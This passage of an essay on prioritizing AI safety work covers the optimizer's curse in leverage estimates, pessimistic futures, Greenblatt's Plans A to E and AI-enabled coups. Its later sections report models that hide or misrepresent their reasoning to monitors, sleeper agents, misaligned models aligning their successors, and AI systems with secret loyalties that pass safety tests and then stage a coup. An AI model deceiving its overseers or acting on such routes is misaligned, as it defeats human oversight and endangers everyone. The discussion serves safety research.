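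*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Call the chosen option A and the truly best option B. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, since otherwise the person would have chosen B. A's true value is no higher than B's. So A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. B's overestimate averages zero because its estimate is unbiased, so A's averages at least zero.

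The same proof, with the signs reversed, shows that the estimate for the lowest-ranked option is too low on average. This is the half of the result that matters for discounted futures. Suppose three futures offer the same leverage, and people's estimates are typically off by a factor of three in either direction. The highest estimate will typically be about 2.5 times too high and the lowest about 2.5 times too low, so the top future will seem to offer more than six times the leverage of the bottom one.

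By comparison, tlevin's early and late multipliers in Multiplier, 3 and 1/3, are nine times apart. tlevin had reasons for rating early higher than late and wasn't just ranking noisy numbers, so the gap may be real, but noise could account for a good part of it.

An error shared by all the estimates doesn't change their ranking. Someone who overrates AI safety work in general, for example, will overrate it in every future. Errors that raise some estimates and lower others make the curse worse, and leverage estimates are prone to them. If someone expects the field to grow faster than it will, they will overestimate how crowded the late years will be compared with the early ones. Relative to the middle years, their leverage estimates will then be too high for early arrival and too low for late arrival.

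### When the curse changes the choice

The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but doesn't necessarily lead to bad decisions. If every estimate is equally noisy, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, though the person who picks it will be disappointed.

This is less reassuring for leverage, because the choice of which future to prioritize should depend on leverage multiplied by probability. An exaggerated gap in leverage can therefore outweigh a real gap in probability.

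Picking the highest estimate can also lead to a worse choice when some estimates are noisier than others. A commenter on Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) illustrates this with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is accurately labeled 50. The other nine each contain 45 coins, but their labels can be off by up to 19 either way, and the highest reads 60. Someone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

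### Correcting an estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what one would have expected before making it, which statisticians call the *prior*. The noisier the estimate, the harder the pull. In the simplest version, where both the true values and the errors follow bell curves, the estimate keeps only this fraction of its distance from the prior:

fraction kept = (spread of true values)² / ((spread of true values)² + (typical error)²)

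Leverage estimates are multipliers, so the calculation uses their logarithms. Suppose that true leverage varies between periods with a standard deviation of ln 2, so that about two-thirds of periods are within a factor of two of the average. Suppose also that the error in an estimate has a standard deviation of ln 3. Then the calculation keeps 0.48 / (0.48 + 1.21), or about 0.28, of the estimate's logarithm. An estimate of 3 times the average shrinks to 3^0.28, or about 1.4 times, and an estimate of 1/3 rises to about 0.73.

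The table applies this to the timeline in which 15%, 25%, 20% and 40% of the important decisions fall in the four periods. It leaves the middle periods' multiplier of 1 unchanged. The spreads are illustrative and not based on data.

| Typical error in the multipliers | Early and late multipliers after correction | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 and 0.33 | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
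| Factor of 2 | 1.7 and 0.58 | 28% | 27% | 21% | 25% |
| Factor of 3 | 1.4 and 0.73 | 22% | 26% | 21% | 31% |
| Factor of 5 | 1.2 and 0.84 | 18% | 26% | 21% | 35% |

If the typical error is a factor of three, the years after 2036 move from last place to first. The years before 2029 stay first only if the typical error is below a factor of about 2.1.

The correction does not change the advice in tlevin's example of the two-year policy degree. The degree is a mistake as long as the early multiplier is above 1.2, and the corrected multiplier is 1.4. The advice would reverse only if the typical error were a factor of about 4.7 or more. The correction does reverse the ranking for the researcher choosing between building monitoring tools and training students. The estimated leverage was 10 for the tools and 2 for the training, and the correction shrinks that fivefold gap to a factor of about 1.6.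 Since late arrival is four times as likely, training students now scores about 2.5 times as high as building tools. The tools would still score higher only if the leverage estimates were typically within about 30% of the truth.

An expected-impact sum should use average leverage rather than the median, which slightly favors the extremes. The corrected figure of 1.4 is a median, and the average is about 1.6 because true leverage could be far above 1.4 but can't fall below zero. If leverage in the middle years is held fixed, the shares become 23%, 24%, 19% and 33%, so the late period still comes first.

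### Why leverage estimates are noisy

The correction matters only if leverage estimates are noisier than the probabilities they are multiplied by, or at least noisy enough to distort the product, and there are good reasons to think they are.

By the earlier formula, leverage depends on three guesses: P(1 − P), the responsiveness k and the total effort b. If each is typically off by a factor of two, and the errors are independent, the leverage estimate is typically off by a factor of about 3.3. The probability of the future is a single guess, so with the same typical error it would be off by only a factor of two.

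For late arrival, b is especially hard to guess because it has to include people who haven't joined the field yet. So the estimate that late arrival offers little leverage is probably noisier than the estimate that early arrival offers a lot, and it should move further toward the average. If the early multiplier is typically off by a factor of two and the late one by a factor of five, the four shares become 25%, 24%, 19% and 32%.

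Leverage estimates also get less feedback than timeline forecasts. A single forecast that transformative AI has a 20% chance of arriving by 2029 is hard to score, but in 2029 everyone will know whether it arrived, and a forecaster's record on many such questions can reveal bad calibration. Checking a leverage estimate requires knowing how things would have gone without the work.

Few people estimate leverage at all, so there are hardly any independent guesses to average, and tlevin's multipliers rest on a single survey.

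Probability estimates are unreliable too. Christian Smith (2019), in *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, describes trying to estimate the probability that anyone will develop whole brain emulation in his lifetime. He starts at 1 in 10,000, then thinks it might be 1 in 100, and compromises on 1 in 1,000. Someone that unsure of their probabilities can't correct only their leverage estimates. They would have to correct both, and the result might favor neither the likely future nor the high-leverage one.

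### Evidence from charity evaluation

Nobody has tested whether the curse affects leverage estimates for AI futures. The nearest evidence comes from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that ranks programs by estimated benefit per dollar. Its estimates often draw on measured results, which AI safety mostly lacks.

In Tanae Rao's *Why GiveWell should use complete uncertainty quantification*, the Bayesian correction moves New Incentives from second place to fourth among GiveWell's top charities. New Incentives pays small sums to Nigerian caregivers who have their children vaccinated. Rao had worked with two colleagues to put error ranges on every number in GiveWell's model. The drop depended on counting all the uncertainty, since with an eighth of the estimated error the ranking didn't change, and with a quarter the charity fell only to third. Rao calls the method rough and no longer endorses every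 argument in the post.

GiveWell has since reviewed the results of some of its grants, and only New Incentives clearly beat its estimate. According to *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), an initial $17 million grant was about twice as cost-effective as predicted, because the program reached twice as many children at half the cost per child. A $65 million grant for chlorine dispensers reached about a third as many users as expected. A grant for mosquito nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo did roughly as well as predicted. GiveWell couldn't tell whether a program advising Tanzania's government on treating pneumonia had met its estimate, because the government was already moving in that direction.

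These four cases don't show the average disappointment that the curse predicts, but they aren't strong evidence against it either, because there are only four, GiveWell chose which grants to examine, and it had already reduced many of its estimates to allow for weak evidence. They do show that even careful estimates made with field data can be off by a factor of two or three. It would be surprising if guesses about AI in the 2040s were more accurate.

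Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) looked at 55 papers on data-driven decisions in the journal *Management Science*. All but two estimated the benefit of their recommendations with a method known to exaggerate it. The exaggeration arises for much the same reason as the optimizer's curse.

### Objections to the correction

The most basic objection is that nobody knows which prior to use. Smith and Winkler's method requires the spread of true values, which people can't observe. Christian Smith thinks the method works well for organizations with long records of both predictions and results, but that effective altruists rarely have such records. He calls its wider use a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for an apparently simple solution that requires something one doesn't have. He thinks inventing a prior doesn't help, because "a state of ignorance is not a probability distribution".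 He would rather compare several different models and trust an option more if it looks good under most of them.

His worry holds for the numbers above. If true leverage varies with a standard deviation of ln 10 instead of ln 2, the threefold multiplier shrinks only to about 2.4, and the years before 2029 still get the largest share, 37%. The correction also depends on the center of the prior. It assumes that, before hearing any arguments, one would expect the same leverage in every period, but someone who thinks early work is plainly easier to aim would start with a higher estimate for the early years.

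But using the multiplier of 3 without adjustment also requires an assumption, either that the survey behind it had almost no error or that leverage varies enormously. Christian Smith could reply that he wouldn't rely on the 3 either, and that is probably the better answer for a decision as close as the ranking of these four periods.

People can also use a prior to dismiss any unusual conclusion. Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell, argued in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)* that donors should adjust rough estimates toward a prior. *Bayesian adjustment does not defeat existential risk charity*, a critical response, argues that this does not rule out very high estimates. But a narrow prior nearly rules them out. If the prior has a spread of ln 2 and the estimate a spread of ln 3, an estimate that one future offers 100 times the usual leverage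 shrinks to less than 4, so arguments of that quality could almost never establish a hundredfold difference. Yet P(1 − P) alone is 250 times larger at a 50% chance of success than at 0.1%. A spread of ln 2 may suit four periods of the same timeline, but it is far too narrow for comparing nearly hopeless futures with ones that could go either way.

Some estimates already include a correction. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023) explains that the organization adjusts individual inputs, for example by cutting the measured effect of deworming on adult income by 87%, and that a further penalty on the final result would count the same doubts twice. GiveWell also says it can't tell whether these adjustments bring its estimates closer to the truth. Respondents to the survey behind tlevin's multipliers may likewise have lowered their first guesses,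 in which case the estimate of 3 needs a smaller correction than the table gives it.

The curse also applies to arguments for neglected futures. Someone who looks through ten overlooked futures for the most promising one is picking the highest of ten noisy estimates. If all ten futures are equally good and the estimates are typically off by a factor of three, the highest estimate will typically be more than five times the true value. The earlier example, in which one more unit of effort did 3.4 times as much good in the grim future as in the open one, deserves the same suspicion if someone went looking for a case like it.

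Overestimates at the top of a ranking are more likely to be corrected than underestimates at the bottom. Some of the people working on the top-ranked future will notice if it offers less than they hoped. Nobody works on the bottom-ranked future, so an estimate that was too low can stay uncorrected for years. Another commenter under Muehlhauser's post recommends giving the most scrutiny to whatever looks best, which is sensible for avoiding disappointment but does nothing to correct the low estimates. A funder could cheaply check those by asking a few people who haven't seen the ranking to estimate the leverage of the futures at the bottom.

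## Futures in which catastrophe is very likely

Futures in which catastrophe is very likely usually rank near the bottom for leverage, but some people in the field think they are also the most probable futures. If those people are right, any error in estimating the leverage of these futures applies to most of what could happen.

### Who expects catastrophe, and why

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, who are among the most confident of catastrophe, think extinction is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow AI systems through training instead of writing their goals, so the systems end up with goals nobody chose. They argue that a system far more capable than people could take the resources people need to live and would have no reason not to, and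 that nobody would survive to learn from the mistake. They don't think it is certain that someone will build superintelligence, and they want governments to prevent it.

Many people inside the AI companies are also alarmed. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who know the companies' internal debates. They say many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models, which have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of these models hide their reasoning or misrepresent it to the people monitoring them. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, and others want the companies to stop training new models. A researcher quoted in Fortune (2026) says that the most senior staff are the most worried, and that the field has only "methods that can nudge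 AIs towards better behavior".

Hubinger's public statements have also become more urgent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), he called most current models pretty well aligned but was very worried about later ones. By September 2026 he was writing that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe.

None of this is an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The two dozen sources are a small fraction of the staff at two large companies, and people who talk to reporters are probably more worried than their colleagues. Someone can also think a model is too unsafe to release and still expect humanity to survive, for instance because they think the company will hold it back.

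Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked that claim for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's own report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that the models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it will rise as they become more capable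 unless safeguards improve too. That is a good reason to take grim futures seriously, but it doesn't show that they are the most likely.

### The case for leaving

Someone who puts the chance of success at 5% or 1% may decide that nothing they do will help, and that they should instead spend the time with their family, or take a well-paid job and donate to charities that save lives now. The formula for leverage seems to support this decision, since P(1 − P) shrinks toward zero as success becomes less likely.

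A low chance of success doesn't by itself make one person's work useless. The philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines that God will toss a coin at the end of time to send everyone to heaven or hell. A stranger offers to fix the coin in exchange for your wallet. The chance of hell is 50%, but that is no reason to hand over your wallet, because the stranger almost certainly can't fix the coin. Similarly, the case for working on AI safety depends on the chance that a person's work averts the catastrophe, so a high P(doom) is neither a reason to do the work nor a reason to quit.

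Thornley thinks that chance is high enough, because the outcome is still open and almost anyone is within about four introductions of a president or the head of an AI company. This argument is weak because being connected to powerful people is not the same as influencing them. The formula gives a more useful estimate, though still a rough one. Suppose the chance of success is 5%, people will have put in 10,000 person-years by the time it matters, and k is 1. One more person-year then raises the chance of success by 0.0475 / 10,000, or about 1 in 210,000. With 8 billion people alive, that saves an expected 38,000 lives. If the chance of success is 0.1%, it saves about 800.

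On these assumptions, leaving to donate enough to save ten lives a year is better only if the chance of success is below about 1 in 80,000. With 100,000 person-years of total effort, the threshold rises to about 1 in 8,000. Few pessimists claim to know that the odds are that bad.

The donations also do less good when catastrophe is likely. A child whom a charity saves from malaria might live another 60 years if there is no catastrophe, but only 15 if one comes in 15 years. If that catastrophe is 95% likely, the child gains about 17 years on average.

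The weakest parts of the calculation are the size and sign of k. A person who says "nothing helps" is claiming that k is close to zero. At a 5% chance of success, k would have to be below about 1/3,800 for the donations to do more good. It could be that low if all the work available to someone follows an approach that can't succeed. Work can also make things worse. One of Thornley's readers pointed out that most people in the field think some respected kinds of safety work increase the risk, though they disagree about which. If a quarter of person-years each do as much harm as a helpful one does good, the expected benefit falls by half, and if half of them do, it disappears. Pessimists therefore have a better reason to leave the field if they suspect their work is harmful than if they only think catastrophe is likely.

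### Two meanings of a 5% chance

Two people can both put the overall chance of success at 5% and still need different plans. One might think the chance is about 5% in every future, while the other thinks it is 50% in a tenth of futures and zero in the rest.

| Belief | Overall chance of success | Average P(1 − P) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% in every future | 5% | 0.0475 |
| 50% in a tenth of futures, 0% in the others | 5% | 0.025 |
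| 100% in a twentieth of futures, 0% in the others | 5% | 0 |

The averages fall because the average of P(1 − P) equals 0.05 × 0.95 (the overall chance times its complement) minus the variance of P between futures. The more P varies between futures, the less an extra person can achieve. The last row is the only one where nothing helps, because the outcome there is already settled and people just don't know what it is.

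The person with the second belief has a better future to aim at, and should choose work that helps in the hopeful tenth of futures, even though it will achieve nothing nine times out of ten. Suppose a project triples the odds of avoiding catastrophe in those futures and does nothing elsewhere. It raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to 75% in those futures, and from 5% to 7.5% overall.

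The person with the first belief would gain nothing from this strategy, because they think no future is better than the others. If they pretend that the odds are even, they will choose work suited to conditions they don't expect, so they should work on the situation as they see it. A project that triples the odds of avoiding catastrophe in every future would raise the chance from 5% to nearly 14%, which gives this person more reason to stay in the field than the other person has.

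Which belief makes sense depends on why success is unlikely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks much depends on how hard the problem is. If it is difficult but within reach of Anthropic's methods, he thinks the company is doing well. If it goes well beyond them, "things look rather grim for everyone". Someone who thinks this way has the second belief, because one unknown fact separates the hopeful futures from the hopeless ones. Hubinger's post includes a graph by Chris Olah, also of Anthropic, that likewise shows the difficulty of AI safety as a range of possibilities.

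The first belief fits someone who expects any rescue to come from a direction nobody can predict. Hopeful futures may still exist, but a person can aim at them only if they can describe how those futures differ from the rest. Yudkowsky holds a bleaker version of this view. He thinks that if a miracle comes, it won't be the one somebody bet on, and that the people who benefit will be those who kept working on the problem as it really looked.

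### Log-odds and "dignity"

In an essay of April 1, 2022, Yudkowsky proposed a way for people to keep working when their chances look terrible. Since they couldn't realistically aim to survive, he suggested that they help humanity "die with dignity". He defined dignity as humanity's log-odds of survival, log₂(P / (1 − P)), where P is the probability of survival. A project that doubles the odds therefore adds one bit of dignity, whether it raises the probability from 0.1% to 0.2% or from 50% to 67%.

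On this scale the logistic success curve is a straight line, so a bit of progress counts equally whatever the starting probability. Going from a 1-in-1,000 chance to even odds takes ten bits. The first adds 0.1 percentage points and the tenth adds 17, but the tenth adds that much only because the other nine came before it. If many people will each contribute a little, a pessimist who looks only at today's change in probability will undervalue the early contributions. Measuring progress in bits can correct this mistake, which is another reason to judge work by the total effort people will eventually make.

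Bits of log-odds are misleading when someone compares different futures. The value of one more unit of work, measured in bits, is p × k / b, which lacks the P(1 − P) factor that discounts futures that are nearly lost or nearly safe. Suppose two futures are equally likely, one with a 0.1% chance of success and the other with a 50% chance. A project that adds one bit in the first raises its chance by 0.1 percentage points. A project that adds half a bit in the second raises its chance by 8.6 points. Someone who maximized expected log-odds would choose the first project, even though the second raises the chance of success about 86 times as much.

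Log-odds are good for comparing projects that would help in the same future, and for letting people with different P(doom)s discuss how useful a project is, but they are a bad way to choose between futures. Yudkowsky meant them mainly as a guard against wishful thinking, and he still wants humanity to survive. His own effort also followed the curve, since he wrote that he had worked hardest when the chance of survival seemed closer to 50% and was now trying a little less hard.

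Jeffrey Ladish replied in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. He accepted Yudkowsky's premises for the sake of argument but found the framing depressing and doubted that it would help him improve the odds. In card games, an "out" is a card that could still win the game, and a losing player should play as if it will come up. This advice suits a person with the second kind of 5% belief. But the outs in AI are guesses, whereas a card player knows which cards are left in the deck, so Yudkowsky's warning about betting on a convenient assumption applies to each of them.

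### Greenblatt's Plans A to E

Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, divides possible futures by how much political will exists to reduce the risk. More political will gives developers more *lead time*, which is the time they can spend on safety before they have to move on to more dangerous systems.

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What safety work gets |
|---|---|---|
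| A | Many governments, in close cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading AI company | The company's lead of 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside the company | Limited computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

In Plan C, the company aims for a quick and possibly messy *handoff*, entrusting further safety work to AI systems. In Plan D, the small team tries to get useful research out of the AI systems and prepare for a plausibly safe handoff. Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% with Plan A's level of will and 75% with Plan E's.

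Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, which depend on people inside AI companies, because even a few of them could make a difference. P(1 − P) alone would make Plan E futures among the best to work on, since it is 0.19 at a 75% risk and only 0.07 at a 7% risk. But in Plan E almost nobody at a company will use the results of technical research, so the research hardly changes the odds and k is small. Greenblatt wants people to work on raising political will there instead. Safety research would be easy to use in Plan A, but that plan needs more international cooperation than the world has.

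In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris considers some of the cases with little will. If the leading company is irresponsible, responsible companies that lag behind should perhaps prioritize research the leader can copy over making their own systems safer. If an irresponsible company is one of several equals, its safety staff should concentrate on preventing it from causing a catastrophe and leave research that benefits everyone to people at the other companies. In both cases, he wants researchers to develop methods now that a company can use on a small budget. This is partly why Redwood Research works on *AI control*, ways to prevent AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned.

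Unlike "assume alignment is easy," this advice gives pessimists something specific to do. A method that ten people can use with few resources should work in several grim futures, including those where the danger comes from haste rather than an unusually hard problem.

### Changing the level of political will

Greenblatt's estimates also show how much a higher level of will would reduce risk. The estimated risk is 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, so a campaign that makes Plan A's future one percentage point more likely, at the expense of Plan E's, would reduce overall risk by 0.68 points. A technical project that helps at only one level of will, which has a 40% chance of occurring, would have to cut the risk at that level by 1.7 points to achieve the same reduction.

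The comparison favors campaigns somewhat too much. A campaign is more likely to shift the world by one level than by four, and the gap in risk between neighboring levels is smaller. The estimates also assume that the extra will causes the lower risk. Some of the gap may exist because governments that can cooperate on AI are probably more competent in general.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Greenblatt co-wrote, describes a ten-year delay of superintelligence, a future much like his Plan A. He and his five co-authors consider it "plausible enough to aim for". Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers" and that people have to avoid the risks if they want the benefits. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list. Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, recommends reading it but doesn't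 endorse it. Another reader doubted that politicians know or care about such documents.

Yudkowsky and Soares want something simpler, a halt that lasts as long as the danger does. After two decades spent mainly on research, their organization, MIRI, had already said in its 2024 strategy that policy and communications would probably come first. Pursuing a halt answers the case for leaving better than perseverance does. If alignment research has almost no chance of succeeding in time, work on alignment has low leverage, but work on a halt doesn't, because a halt doesn't require solving alignment first.

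Political will can also change quickly. Mills reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed industry-wide limits on AI development and its chief executive had publicly praised the idea. These statements are far from a binding agreement, but they are a reason to revise estimates of political will made in 2023.

### Delay and less bad failures

Some work is valuable even if the catastrophe still happens. If someone delays a catastrophe by a year, 8 billion people live a year longer. Even if the delay took 100,000 person-years of campaigning, each person-year of work would add 80,000 years of life, the equivalent of more than 1,300 lives of 60 years.

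The benefit of delay depends on the chance of failure, 1 − P, so the hopelessness discount doesn't apply to it. In the earlier example, the grim future accounted for about a third of the value of the next hour spent on raising the chance of success. If delay is equally achievable in the grim, open and safe futures, they account for 84%, 15% and 1% of the value of an hour spent on delay.

About 60 million people die every year, and delaying AI could mean losing some whom a good outcome would have saved. In a future with a 5% chance of success, a one-year delay gains an expected 7.6 billion years of life and loses at most 3 million lives. The delay is worthwhile unless each of those people would otherwise have gained more than about 2,500 years. With a 95% chance of success, the break-even point is only seven years, so delay probably does harm unless it also improves the odds. Campaigners who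 slow only one careful company may not gain any time, since its rivals can continue.

Other work would make the failure less bad. An AI takeover could kill everyone, leave people alive with a small share of the universe's resources, or cause enormous suffering. Tobias Baumann, who researches how to prevent such suffering, has proposed giving AI systems *surrogate goals*. Developers would make a system care about something harmless as much as about its real goals. An opponent trying to extort the system could then threaten the harmless thing, and nobody would suffer if the opponent carried out the threat.

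This work is attractive mainly because it may require less than alignment does. An AI that controls a galaxy would give up almost nothing by leaving people the solar system, so a slight concern for them might be enough. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that developers can't choose a system's goals, developers can't reliably give it a slight concern either. A near miss might also be worse than a complete failure, if a system keeps people alive but misunderstands what is good for them. So the discount for hopelessness no longer applies, but k may be very small or even negative.

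### Risk that continues after this century

Everything above assumes that surviving is worth the same however dangerous the world is. The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), where he argues that people who think existential risk is high should often value reducing it less. In his simplest model, each century that humanity survives has the value v, and every century has the same risk r of extinction. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/r centuries in all, counting this one. So:

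value of reducing this century's risk by δ = δ × v / r

If r, the risk of catastrophe per century, is 1%, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth one century. The same cut is worth a twentieth of a century if r is 20% and about a hundredth if r is 95%, because high risk in later centuries takes away most of what surviving this one would have gained.

Most pessimists about AI would reply that the danger is temporary, because an aligned superintelligence could prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. If the risk then drops to 0.1% per century, a one-point cut this century adds ten expected centuries of survival. Thorstad argues that pessimists need to give reasons for expecting that drop, since they can't infer it from the size of the present risk. A lasting drop is easier to defend if alignment is solved than if AI development is only halted temporarily, because the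 danger returns when the halt ends unless researchers have used the time well.

The objection hardly affects the case based on benefits to people alive today, since few of them would outlive the century anyway. The estimate of 38,000 lives per person-year counted only them, so it doesn't depend on how long humanity lasts afterwards.

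## Futures in which alignment succeeds but misuse or concentrated power does the damage

People who expect alignment to succeed often discount that future because they think it will go well anyway. They usually mean only that AI will not take over, which leaves open who controls the aligned systems and what those people want.

The example of the grim, open and safe futures shows how much this matters. The safe future had a 95% chance of success and only 11% of the marginal value. Suppose now that the chances of success (5%, 50% and 95%) cover only AI takeover. Suppose also that wherever there is no takeover, there is a 40% chance that people use AI to cause some other permanent catastrophe, such as a dictatorship that nobody can remove. If effort and responsiveness are the same for both problems, the next unit of work has these values:

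| Future | Probability | Work against takeover | Work against the other catastrophes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grim | 60% | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Open | 20% | 0.030 | 0.024 |
| Safe | 20% | 0.006 | 0.046 |

The safe future is now the best place to work, as long as the work isn't about takeover. The 40% figure is illustrative. If the true figure is below about 26%, work against takeover in the open future is worth more. But someone who rules out working on the safe future after considering only takeover is in effect assuming that the figure is close to zero.

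### The two-factor model

The table relies on a simple model:

value of the future = probability of no takeover × value of a future without takeover

Work with takeover impact raises the first factor, and work with trajectory impact raises the second.

*The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025) uses a version of this model with factors called Surviving (S) and Flourishing (F). S is the chance of avoiding any near-total loss of value this century, so it also accounts for risks such as a pandemic that permanently ends civilization. F is the average value of the future if we survive, on a scale where 1 is about the best future one could realistically hope for. Forethought suggests that S might be 80% and F only 10%. Raising F by one percentage point would then add 0.8 points to the expected value of the future, while raising S by one point would add 0.1. Closing the same fraction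 of each factor's gap to 100% would add 36 times as much value for F as for S, because F also has more room to improve.

The low value of F depends on an ethical judgment. A peaceful and prosperous world can score 10% if the best possible future would be ten times better. Someone who thinks such a world is 90% as good as the best one would value a point of S slightly more than a point of F.

Forethought thinks the problem of F is about 100 times larger than the problem of S, 10 to 100 times more neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. If the differences in neglectedness and tractability roughly cancel out, as Forethought says, work on F should be about 100 times better. Forethought concludes only that the two are at least "in the same ballpark", which is sensible because the 100-fold figure is the product of three rough guesses.

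One of Forethought's arguments reduces the value of preventing catastrophe even for people who are good at it. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and an F of 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and an F of 1%. If someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run, since that's where most catastrophes happen. The future they saved has an expected F of 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average they would have assumed. The size of the effect depends on these invented numbers, and Forethought admits that the correlation between catastrophe risk and F could go the other way.

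The model also shows how much people with different estimates of takeover risk should disagree about priorities. In the forum discussion of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), a reader argued that takeover matters more than every other problem in the paper because it is the default outcome. The reply compared a person who puts the risk of takeover at 60% with one who puts it at 1%. If both kinds of work are equally tractable and neglected, the first person should find work on takeover 60 times as important as the second does. But the first should still find other work about 0.4 times (40/99) as important as the second does, because it is useful in the 40% of cases without takeover.

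The factor of 60 holds if a given amount of work removes the same fraction of any risk. With the S-curve formula, the factor would be 0.24 / 0.0099, or about 24. Under either assumption, the two people disagree greatly about takeover and only moderately about everything else.

If futures without AI takeover lose half of their potential value on average, someone who puts the probability of takeover at 60% should rate work on preventing it 1.5 times as important as work on improving the other futures, so they need not split their time evenly. Someone at 90% should rate takeover work nine times as important, and someone at 1% should rate the other work 99 times as important.

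### Will alignment happen by default?

People who expect takeover risk to be low often say that alignment will happen "by default", but they mean different things by it. A forum writer who tried to sort out the views separated five:

- Intelligence brings good behavior with it, so a misaligned superintelligence may be impossible.
- Companies will avoid releasing dangerously misaligned systems because it's bad for business.
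- Business incentives will be enough when combined with ordinary regulation and ordinary concern among employees.
- Alignment needs special effort, but an amount that people could realistically make.
- Catastrophe is likely unless governments stop or sharply restrict AI development.

The writer gives the fourth view a bit less than 50% but wants most work to assume it, because special effort is both necessary and sufficient under that view. The writer calls futures in which choices make the most difference "affectable worlds". This is leverage reasoning, applied only to misalignment. The writer notes that even if the first view is right, people could still affect how fast AI develops, who benefits from it and who misuses it. So even in a future where people can do little about misalignment, they may be able to do a lot about who holds power.

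"Alignment by default" can also assume a great deal of alignment work. One forum commenter gives it about a 40% chance, where the default is that hundreds of very smart people work on alignment day and night. A researcher who left the field because of that estimate would be removing a small part of the work it assumes.

Developers have mostly managed to align the models they have released, which is the best evidence for optimism about alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger says he has lowered his estimate of the chance that training a model to predict text would by itself produce catastrophic misalignment, from 5–10% in early 2024 to 1–5%. But he thinks researchers have met only the easy versions of the other problems. People can still check current models' work directly, and the misaligned behavior found so far was easy to spot because the models wrote down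 their bad reasoning. Either may stop being true as models become more capable.

A commenter replied that developers can fail many times and learn from each failure, and that they can use each aligned model to supervise the next one, which is only slightly smarter. Hubinger answers that a misaligned model doesn't need to be able to seize power itself, because if it helps design its successor, it can align that successor to its own goals. He also expects the ability gap between successive models to widen, which would make supervision harder each round.

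In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (July 2026), a researcher at OpenAI and Harvard made a related case for optimism, arguing that current models show "bounded misalignment". They cheat on a task or misunderstand it, but they don't pretend to do it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If that remains true, one model can monitor another without the two conspiring. Employees told reporters in November that some unreleased models hide or misrepresent their reasoning. This makes the researcher's claim harder to believe, although a model could hide a shortcut without having any long-term goal of its own.

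This evidence doesn't support much confidence either way. Someone who puts the chance of takeover at 50% should give work on misuse and concentrated power half the value it would have if takeover were impossible. That discount is small compared with those that usually follow from leverage reasoning.

### AI-enabled coups

Even dictators depend on soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove this limit once it surpasses top human experts in areas such as weapons design, strategy and hacking. A small group, or even one person, could then seize a state, including an established democracy.

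The simplest route is to replace the people who might refuse orders. Suppose an army rushes to buy AI-controlled robots during a crisis, and the developers train them to obey both the law and the head of state without specifying which comes first. Some of the robots may then carry out illegal orders that human soldiers would have refused. This could happen even if the head of state had no plan for a coup when the army bought the robots.

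*Secret loyalties* are harder to detect. An AI company could replace most of its researchers with AI systems that follow any legal instruction. The chief executive tells these systems to make the next generation loyal to the chief executive, and no other human knows. That generation designs the one after it with the same loyalty. Eventually the army buys robots that run on the company's systems. The robots pass the army's safety tests and then stage a coup. The coup would need only part of the army, since a few battalions have been enough for past coups when other forces did not intervene.

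Researchers have already built small-scale "sleeper agents", models that hide their goals until they can act on them, and have had some success in catching them. The commenter who disagreed with Hubinger points out that probes, simple tools that read a model's internal activity, were very good at detecting deception in the sleeper agents. But a company whose AI is far ahead of its inspectors' AI might be able to hide a loyalty from such tools.

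A few people might also keep the best systems to themselves. If these systems are as efficient as the human brain, AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies by 2030. Someone with exclusive access could use them to develop weapons without human staff who might blow the whistle, or to hack into the army's existing robots.

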